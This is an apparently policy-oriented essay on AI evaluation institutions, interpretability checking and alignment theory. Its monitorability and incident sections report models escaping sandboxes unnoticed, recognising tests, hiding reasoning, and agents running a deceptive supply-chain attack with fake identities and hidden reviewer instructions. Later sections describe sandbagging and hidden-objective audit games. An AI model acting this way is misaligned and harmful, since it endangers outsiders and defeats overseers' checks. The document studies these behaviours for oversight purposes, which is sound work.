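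The contest seems to have helped the field. Researchers at Cornell University ran successive versions of their search system on the questions from each year and found that its performance had roughly doubled by the end of the 1990s. In 2010 RTI International, an American research institute, published a cost-benefit study that NIST had commissioned. RTI surveyed search researchers in companies and universities about how they used TREC's collections, methods and meetings, and estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners spent had produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers.

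RTI also estimated that web search had improved by more than 200% between 1999 and 2009. It credited TREC with about a third of the improvement, which may have saved American users up to 3.15 billion hours. This figure is much weaker than the first. Nobody could observe a world without TREC, so RTI relied on the judgement of people in the field, and those who had benefited most were probably the most willing to answer a survey. The same objection applies to the return to researchers, but even if respondents had reported twice the true value, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs.

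Several things that made NIST's TREC contests work are missing from tests of dangerous AI. TREC's competitors wanted high scores, so they worked to get the best performance from their own systems. A developer whose model may help with bioweapons would rather score low. NIST could also publish its questions after each contest, whereas a published AI test may end up in the next model's training data, and some tests are too dangerous to publish. A ranking isn't enough either, because a minister wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and its rank among other models doesn't show that.

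The design suits AI better when the competitors again want to win. A state evaluator could give several teams the same agents and ask each to build the monitor that catches the most sabotage. It could also ask teams to get past the same safeguard. The evaluator would pool every method that worked, and specialists with security clearance would grade how dangerous each one was. Later safeguards would have to withstand the whole pool. As with TREC, a good result would be little evidence that a safeguard could stop an attack no team had thought of. The AI Security Institute has taken steps in this direction. It offered a bounty to outsiders who wrote new tests or better software for running agents, and it ran a game to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

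TREC also let groups publish their results in the proceedings but not use them in advertisements, which made it safer for a company to enter a contest it might lose. AI evaluators could copy this rule unchanged.

### Sharing the software

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far done more to share its tools than to run common contests. It released Inspect in April 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a scoring method. A researcher can change one part and keep the others, for instance by giving the same tasks to an agent with more tools. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, along with tools for isolating agents and reading their logs. In June 2026 it published a playbook for the whole system, which it suggested other organisations could use to build an AISI of their own.

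Government evaluators have also used tools made by AI companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built some of its alignment tests on Petri, a free program from Anthropic that uses one model to test another in invented situations. AISI's version imitates the inside of an AI company to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

Inspect lets a small nonprofit start testing without first spending a year writing software, but it doesn't set common tasks and scoring as TREC did. Two laboratories using it can choose different tasks, computing limits and graders, so their scores may not be comparable. An international network of ten members, including AISI and its American counterpart, has begun to agree on common methods. It completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*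 (2026).

### When a model may recognise the test

Unlike the search programs in TREC, language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and may then behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described how an agent in one of its isolated environments identified the institute by name and one of the human operators, despite its precautions.

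This matters more if people can't see what a model is doing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the reasoning models write out before they act. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) studied monitorability in models that AISI tested before release and concluded that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

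One experiment measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the less a monitor can learn from reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In another experiment, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

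In a third experiment, models were asked to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT.

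These rates leave out runs where the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up only about 16% of the total. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps. The results are good evidence that monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable, but they don't show how likely a released model is to escape from a well-defended system.

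In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves well in such a test, an evaluator can't tell how it would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. More tests of the same kind won't help, whoever runs them. An evaluator needs more realistic tests, and access to the model's full reasoning to see when it still suspects one. A state evaluator can have that access, and so can an embedded assessor if the developer's terms allow it. But AISI didn't name DERWENT's developer, so readers can't connect its score with any product.

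### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test began acting against people who had nothing to do with it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) using 122 runs across seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents went outside the task and acted on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

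In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach anyone who installed the software. Mythos 5 used several false identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the change. A member of the public became suspicious of the code and examined it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer never approved it. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases.

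Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had made several choices that allowed it. It gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and developers' filters against cyber misuse were off so that AISI could measure the models' full ability. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't review that judgement soon enough. Mistakes in some instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

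One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI described this as collaboration. It is also a measurement problem, because evaluators usually treat repeated runs as independent when they calculate how often something happens.

AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

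### Two explanations

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses. They had shared findings and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task. Besides carrying out the supply-chain attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation and tried to hide instructions where an AI code reviewer would read them, according to XenoSpectrum.

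Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They went back to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added facts to its summary of its earlier work showing that the maintainer was a real person. Then they let it continue with simulated tools and no internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

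After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it kept attacking in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. It often used bad evidence to justify attacking. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for one. Whenever its arguments were clearly invalid, they were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely cause is training that favours finishing tasks.

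Simple ignorance doesn't easily explain the pattern, but the proposed cause is less certain. The researchers relied on what models wrote about themselves and couldn't examine how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. Anthropic has that information, so a developer may be able to test an explanation that a state evaluator can only suggest.

AISI then gave eight models 100 simulated cyber tasks to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

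| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
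| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Given the last column, GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its output in 89% of runs stated that the tools were returning invented results.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared and that newer Anthropic models did much better. The size of the improvement depends on the test. According to Ticong, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1 in an earlier set of simulations. That is a much smaller drop than AISI found.

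Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' results, XenoSpectrum reported, but AISI couldn't rule out that these models were simply better at recognising a test. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

Both explanations could be partly right. A proper test would compare versions of one model from before and after the change in training, in situations that neither version recognises as a test. Anthropic has the versions, and AISI has experience of building such situations. But neither organisation is neutral, because Anthropic benefits if its training gets the credit, and AISI, whose test failed to contain the agents, looks better if the model is mainly at fault. AISI is sharing the records with METR for an independent review.

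### Where to house a dangerous test

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it had finished the first phase of its security changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, and could resume most evaluation work. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs evaluations and their environments. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in cyber tests. AISI also committed to checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

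Running such tests outside government would not obviously have been safer, though a minister might conclude from the incident that a government body shouldn't run them at all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

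Tests therefore went wrong at a state evaluator, at developers, and in environments that a contractor had built. The number of known cases can't show which kind of organisation is safest, because nobody knows how many tests each ran or how many failures went unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of its cases. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January. A wider search then covered some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A small nonprofit could easily have missed all four cases.

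This is a reason to judge a host by its controls more than by its legal form. Before running a dangerous test, any organisation should be able to show that the agent can't reach outsiders, that somebody will notice within minutes if it tries, and that one named person can stop every run. AISI has an advantage here because it can get help from the state's security experts. But when a government test goes wrong, the government loses authority while it is asking companies to be more careful.

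Isolating a test from the internet may lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do, because a real attacker would have internet access. Evaluators can compromise by giving agents access to copies of outside services and a short list of approved downloads. However, agents may notice that the services are fake, which brings back the problem of models that recognise a test.

### Giving routine tests to other assessors

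The state's advantages are concentrated in a few steps, so AISI could consider handing the more ordinary tests to independent institutions. A test is a candidate when it uses public knowledge, its method is settled, and different graders give nearly the same score. Checking whether a new model refuses a standard list of criminal requests would qualify. AISI could then keep the tests that need secret information and those where a developer and an assessor disagree about the result.

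Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help build a British industry of independent testing firms. AISI would maintain Inspect as common software and help define the requirements for testing systems in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met those requirements. The government has an £11 million fund for new testing methods. It estimates that, with the right support, the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That forecast gives the Treasury a reason to be interested, but it isn't evidence that the tests would be good.

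The better argument for having firms run routine tests is that specialists are scarce. A team of specialists that spends three weeks on tests any competent firm could run could have used that time to look for unknown attacks. Several firms could also test different models at once when releases come close together, which a single institute may be unable to do.

One obstacle is that an accreditation body needs standards to check laboratories against, and AI testing has few settled methods. When the American centre took on new voluntary evaluations, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use. Certifying firms too early might give official approval to an outdated test. AISI would have to publish standards, revise them often and withdraw tests that were no longer informative.

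A developer who pays for a test can also choose the tester, and may prefer a lenient one. Nonprofits that refuse developers' money avoid this pressure, though they still need developers' consent. Developers may cooperate with AISI partly because it provides routine tests. If a private firm could provide the same service, a developer might stop giving the government access at all, and Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 suggests that AISI can't count on goodwill.

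The July incident raises a more serious objection, because AISI had considered that test a routine cyber evaluation until its agents started deceiving strangers. A familiar test can become dangerous when it is run on a new model. A government that hands tests over should therefore sort them by the harm a misbehaving agent could do, as well as by how well people understand the method. A firm could safely run a test in which the model only answers questions. Tests that give an agent tools, network access and no safeguards should go only to organisations whose containment the state has inspected, and AISI should probably keep those that involve the most capable unreleased models.

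The best models for new assessors to start with are those whose weights are free to download. Firms can test these without the developer's permission, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can rerun any result it doubts. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. New assessors could therefore practise on abilities AISI had already studied before testing a model that nobody outside its developer had seen.

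## Who should do basic interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, like new testing firms, can begin with open models. Developers still seem the natural choice to do this research because they have the most capable models, but how much of it they should do depends on the stage a method has reached. Each method has to be discovered, scaled to the most capable models, and checked to confirm that it detects what its inventors say it detects.

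The simple classifier described earlier, which uses a model's activations to separate lies from truths, is called a probe. One person can build a probe for a small model. Scaling it up means fitting it to a model perhaps a hundred times larger, spread over many chips, and running it fast enough to be useful. To check that the probe really responds to lying, testers need models whose behaviour they already know.

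| Stage | Weights | Computing power | Engineering | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a method | A small open model | One or a few chips | The researcher's own code | University or nonprofit |
| Scaling it | The strongest models | Many linked chips | A team that knows the developer's systems | Developer |
| Checking it | Many models with known behaviour, then the model in question | Modest for small models, large at the end | Training the test models and keeping the testers blind | University, nonprofit or state evaluator |

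### What open weights allow

At the usual precision, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes of memory and fits easily on one high-end chip with 80 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, needs 810 gigabytes, or at least 11 such chips, just to hold its weights. Someone must also split the model among the chips and adapt the experimental code to the split model.

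Many academics have avoided the difficulty of working with large models by studying weaker ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (guessing scores 25%). Much better open models were available at the time. These figures are old, but models too large for one machine are still hard to study for the same reasons.

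The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service for running interpretability experiments on large models. Northeastern University received $9 million for it from the US National Science Foundation (Northeastern University, 2024). A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using free software called NNsight. The software turns the experiment into a list of instructions for reading or changing activations at particular points, and sends the list to a computing centre that has already loaded the model. The centre carries out the instructions while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Many people can share one copy of the model, so nobody has to pay for 11 chips to use them for an hour.

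The largest language model listed on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is still Llama 3.1 405B, now more than two years old. A public service like this needs a budget for loading new models as well as for the original machines. German universities have studied the feasibility of a European counterpart, *eDIF* (2025), with advice from the American team.

### Looking for planted misbehaviour

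Checking an interpretability method is hard because nobody knows which hidden behaviours an ordinary model has, if any. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is.

Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025. It trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated grader used in training, even by means its users wouldn't want, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, that people can try to label. But the teams also had other techniques, so their success is evidence for the audit as a whole, not for the autoencoder alone.

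*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game that AISI ran with people from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI. The goal was to detect models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret signal, and three were harmless. A blue team of similar size received the weights of all five and had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models.

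The blue team classified only one model correctly, while random guessing would have gotten two or three right on average. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Probes had indicated deception in Cedar across many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. It had some reason for doubt, because the probes were also triggered by double negatives, which the red team had taught one of the harmless models to overuse.

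The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging, and the team finished with two of five right. The team ran out of time to try this on the one test where the other sandbagger was hiding its ability, but Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have worked. Across the experiments, training on one correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it to developers more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

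One blue team and five models are too few to establish how often auditors would fail. The red team also trained the sandbagging directly, and sandbagging that arose without such training might be easier or harder to detect.

A human team can play a game like this only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of an open model, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses.

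It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by having another AI write many different fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. On the models easiest to audit, tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points.

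More information can hurt because an investigator has to decide what to follow up. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced confessions to misconduct they had never been trained in, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Better investigators may use the same tools more effectively, so the results depend on both the tool and its user.

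### Doubts about the planted models

A tool may also appear useful when asking the model would have worked as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Carnegie Mellon University. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving a car purchase based on three of ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation and some gave none. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

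When the model's explanations were true, asking the model did at least as well as any method that examined its internals. When they were false or missing, methods that estimate how strongly each fact influenced the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. That gain is small, but false or missing explanations are the case that matters most for alignment. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

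The way researchers plant a behaviour may make it unnaturally easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how easily methods that examine a model's internals found a quirk depended heavily on how it had been trained in. Quirks were often harder to find when they were part of the model's normal training instead of being added at the end. The models had only about a billion weights each, and the differences may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

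Researchers can avoid this problem by studying behaviour that nobody planted, provided they can establish its cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) established causes by editing prompts. For instance, Google's open model Gemma misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed two of the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the names had misled the model. An investigation like this costs a dollar or two, so the team could run thousands.

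They then gave another AI the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had done well on planted behaviours didn't improve its predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The result was the same with predictor AIs from three companies. Karvonen had led the development of one of the tools, so the negative result didn't come from a rival. But the test is narrow, and a tool that doesn't help predict the effect of renaming an input might still reveal that a model is lying.

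Together, the experiments suggest that interpretability has plenty of methods but too few good ways to check them. A funder with money for one more project should probably spend it on checking existing methods.

### Whether developers have to do the work

All these experiments, from the sandbagging game onwards, used models with downloadable weights, so the researchers needed no developer's permission. Researchers can also make discoveries without having the strongest models. A pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens, a common way of reading a model's half-formed predictions from its intermediate layers, in a 2020 post. In 2023, a group outside the major developers and a team at Anthropic each published work applying sparse autoencoders to language models.

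The argument for having developers do the work is much stronger for scaling. They have the weights, copies of the model from different points in its training, and the training data. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also note that some abilities appear only in the largest models. A probe for whether a model suspects it is being tested will find little in a small model that never suspects this. If developers left scaling to outsiders, those outsiders might not learn for months whether a method worked on the models people were using.

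A developer can keep a model in its own hands while outside researchers run experiments on it. NDIF keeps the weights in one place and lets researchers submit experiments from elsewhere, and a company could offer the same arrangement for a closed model. It would need to limit how much data the researchers could take away, since large numbers of activations might reveal trade secrets. It would also see what they were looking for, which is awkward if they want to check the company's own claims. An assessor working inside the company might avoid moving the data but would have the same difficulty keeping the experiment private.

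When a developer checks its own model, its stake in the result matters more than its ownership of the model. A probe that finds deception just before a release could delay the product. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the check before a government relies on it. Developers' research still has value, and Anthropic staff helped produce the discouraging results on both planted and natural behaviour.

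### The Reichsanstalt

A state evaluator could do much of this checking, which is research into measurement, but it would have to keep the research going while ministers waited for test reports. Germany founded the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt in Berlin in 1887 to do both kinds of work. Its physics section did research, and its technical section tested materials and instruments.

The industrialist Werner von Siemens had argued that the state should pay for research too difficult and expensive to bring a company any immediate profit, and offered half a million marks in land or money, according to a history by PTB (2012), the institution's successor. His plan for the physics section included repeating old measurements with better equipment, which companies would have had little reason to fund. A board of 24 people from government, science and industry reviewed the programme and approved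 appointments.

The Reichsanstalt's most famous research began because Berlin had to choose between gas and electricity for its street lights, and comparing them required a better standard of brightness. A hot object glows with a mixture of wavelengths, and for an ideal object, called a black body, the mixture depends only on temperature. If physicists could make a black body and find the formula for its radiation, they would have a standard that anyone could reproduce.

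They first had to build the instruments. In 1892 Ferdinand Kurlbaum and Otto Lummer developed a device for measuring radiation, and in 1895 Lummer and Wilhelm Wien proposed using a heated cavity with a small hole as the black body, as Hollandt (2012) explains in *The Black Body and the Quantization of the World*. Wien published a formula in 1896 that seemed to fit. For wavelength λ and absolute temperature T, with constants a and b, it gives the intensity as

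aλ⁻⁵e^(−b/λT).

Lummer and his colleague Pringsheim then measured a hotter cavity at longer wavelengths and found more radiation than Wien's formula allowed. Heinrich Rubens and Kurlbaum, *Lummer, Otto Richard* relates, were a competing team, and they confirmed the failure at longer wavelengths still. On 7 October 1900 Rubens told Max Planck, a theorist at the university in Berlin. That same day Planck found a formula that fitted all the measurements:

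aλ⁻⁵/(e^(b/λT) − 1).

Planck's formula differs from Wien's only by the 1. Wien's formula is too low by a fraction e^(−b/λT). For an object at 1,600 °C, that is about 0.05% at a wavelength of 1 micrometre, 28% at 6 and 60% at 15. A physicist who worked only at the shortest wavelengths could have tested Wien's formula for years without finding an error. Planck tried to explain his formula two months later, and that attempt began quantum physics.

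An interpretability method that has worked only on small models, or only on behaviours planted in one way, is in a similar position to Wien's formula in 1896. Finding where it fails takes better apparatus, in this case a wide range of models with known behaviour and a way to run experiments on very large ones. A state evaluator has the permanent staff and steady budget to build that apparatus, but it doesn't need to employ the person who explains the failure. Planck, who explained why Wien's formula failed, never worked in the Reichsanstalt's laboratories, and Rubens held a post at Berlin's technical university.

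The comparison with black-body measurement is weak in one respect: AI models differ from one another and change every few months, while the radiation from a black body at a given temperature is the same everywhere and does not change over time. An evaluator's tools would therefore become outdated much faster than a cavity and a thermometer.

In 1898 the Reichsanstalt acquired its first legal duties, which included testing electrical instruments, according to PTB's *About us*. The law now required the institution to do testing but not research. Measurable work tends to crowd out other work in that situation, though it is less certain that this happened at the Reichsanstalt. PTB dates the end of the institution's heyday to 1933, when the Nazis took power, and credits Emil Warburg, president before the First World War, with a turn towards new physics, new sources of money and a new departmental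 structure. But an anniversary history is unlikely to include complaints about lost research, so it can't rule out a slower decline. Putting research and testing in separate sections may not protect research once testing has legal deadlines.

### A state laboratory on a campus

The US government does some of its measurement research inside a university. In 1962 the University of Colorado and what is now NIST founded JILA, a joint institute on the university's campus in Boulder. Government scientists and professors work in the same building and supervise the same doctoral students.

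In 1995, Eric Cornell of NIST and Carl Wieman of the University of Colorado made the first Bose–Einstein condensate at JILA, the two institutions' joint institute, by cooling atoms until they behaved as a single quantum object. John Hall of NIST shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physics for research that included the optical frequency comb, a laser technique for measuring the frequency of light very precisely. Tara Fortier studied closely related lasers at JILA for her doctorate and now leads a project in NIST's Time and Frequency Division. Her career shows how a joint institute can give a government laboratory both a method and someone who knows how to use it.

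JILA shows that a standards body can support open-ended research for decades without running it from headquarters. Its prizes don't prove that the arrangement caused the discoveries, since good physicists might have made them in separate laboratories. AISI could set up something similar with a university. AISI staff would bring problems from real tests, such as the probes set off by double negatives, and students would work on them using open models. Secret findings and unreleased models would have to stay in AISI's secure offices, so students couldn't study some of the most interesting material, a restriction that JILA's physicists seldom face.

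### When an evaluator should adopt a method

An evaluator can use an immature method to decide where to look next. In the sandbagging game, the blue team should have treated its probe readings as a reason to spend more time on Cedar. Evaluators need a better method for results that may delay a release or reassure a minister, and the experiments suggest what standards that method should meet.

- It finds things that a skilled tester with the same number of hours misses by prompting alone.
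- It works on behaviours that researchers planted in several different ways, and on some that nobody planted.
- People who didn't invent it get the same results without knowing which models are harmless.
- The evaluator knows how often it raises false alarms.
- The developer hasn't trained the model to evade it.

False alarms matter because dangerous models may be rare. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and a probe catches 90% of sandbaggers but also flags 10% of the other models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 45 sandbaggers and 95 harmless models, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A developer whose product was delayed by a false alarm could fairly complain.

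Measuring a probe's false-alarm rate takes more models than most experiments have used. If a probe raises no alarms on three harmless models, the number in the final sandbagging game, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires 59 harmless models with no alarms, and the models must differ enough to count as separate tests. No university group will want to maintain such a collection for years, because it would yield few publications. A state evaluator could maintain one, much as a standards laboratory keeps reference materials.

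Part of the collection would have to stay secret. If a developer uses a probe during training, the model may learn to avoid the pattern the probe detects and keep lying. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training against internal detectors because earlier research had shown that such training can defeat the detectors. Their results therefore apply to a probe the developer has never used in training.

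None of the methods tested in these experiments yet meets all five requirements. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is already studying probes for deception and considers it essential to compare them with methods that don't look inside the model. To make that comparison on unreleased models, AISI should ask developers for activations and for control over the text format. The best tools in *AuditBench* depended on that control, and an ordinary chat service may not allow it. If a probe eventually meets all five requirements, AISI will have to check it again on each new generation of models.

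## Who should do alignment theory and other long-range research

A government can specify in advance what a better deception probe should do, such as catch sandbagging models and raise few false alarms, but it can't specify the results it wants from alignment theory. In 2018 no official could have asked for a proof that debate works for "sufficiently stable" arguments, because nobody yet knew that stability mattered. Results can take years, and few people can tell an important theorem from one that is merely correct. Many of those people work on approaches that compete for the same money, so a ministry seeking their advice may be consulting the applicant's rival or friend.

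### Eight years of work on debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. They proved that a judge limited to quick calculations could settle much harder questions by watching two ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. But in 2020 Beth Barnes, also at OpenAI, pointed out that realistic debaters might fail to find an error hidden in a complicated argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, working with Irving and Georgios Piliouras, got around this for a limited class of problems in 2024. A year later they extended the result to problems that people can break into parts so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole.

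*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method with a stronger guarantee for the same problems. In its running example, an AI called Alice has written a social science paper and needs to defend one of its assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails the test, at most 49 actually do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If an opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

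If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let Bob object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses. She therefore has to use arguments that would survive a few mistakes, which seems reasonable when fallible people will judge the evidence.

If a person can't judge even a single paper, Alice breaks its claim into smaller ones, Bob picks again, and they continue until a person can judge the claim Bob picked. If Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ each time, the chance of reaching one after d levels is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 191 repetitions would catch a false claim with 95% probability. Each repetition requires a person to judge only one small claim. By comparison, if every claim had 99 parts, checking all the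 smallest claims would take 99³ judgements, or about 970,000.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than this if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions without assuming anything about how they answer. All earlier debate theory treated human judgement this way. To do much better, theorists will need to know something about how people judge, such as which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. Cognitive scientists may be better placed to learn this than the computer scientists who proved the limit.

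The theoretical model of debate may also be based on the wrong difference between people and AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's main advantage is probably its ability to learn facts people haven't learnt, more than its faster computation. Experiments have only partly tested debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is encouraging, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a weak AI model is a poor substitute for a human judge. Debate would be most useful for tasks with no automatic way to check the answer, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves those tasks to future work.

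No single institution made all of this progress. The idea of debate and the main objection to it came from one developer, and people at another developer, AISI and two American universities worked on the answer. A funder judging debate in 2021 would have seen a promising idea with a serious flaw and no fix.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research on alignment and on controlling systems that may be misaligned. It began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several philanthropic funders, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation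 and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The recipients came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

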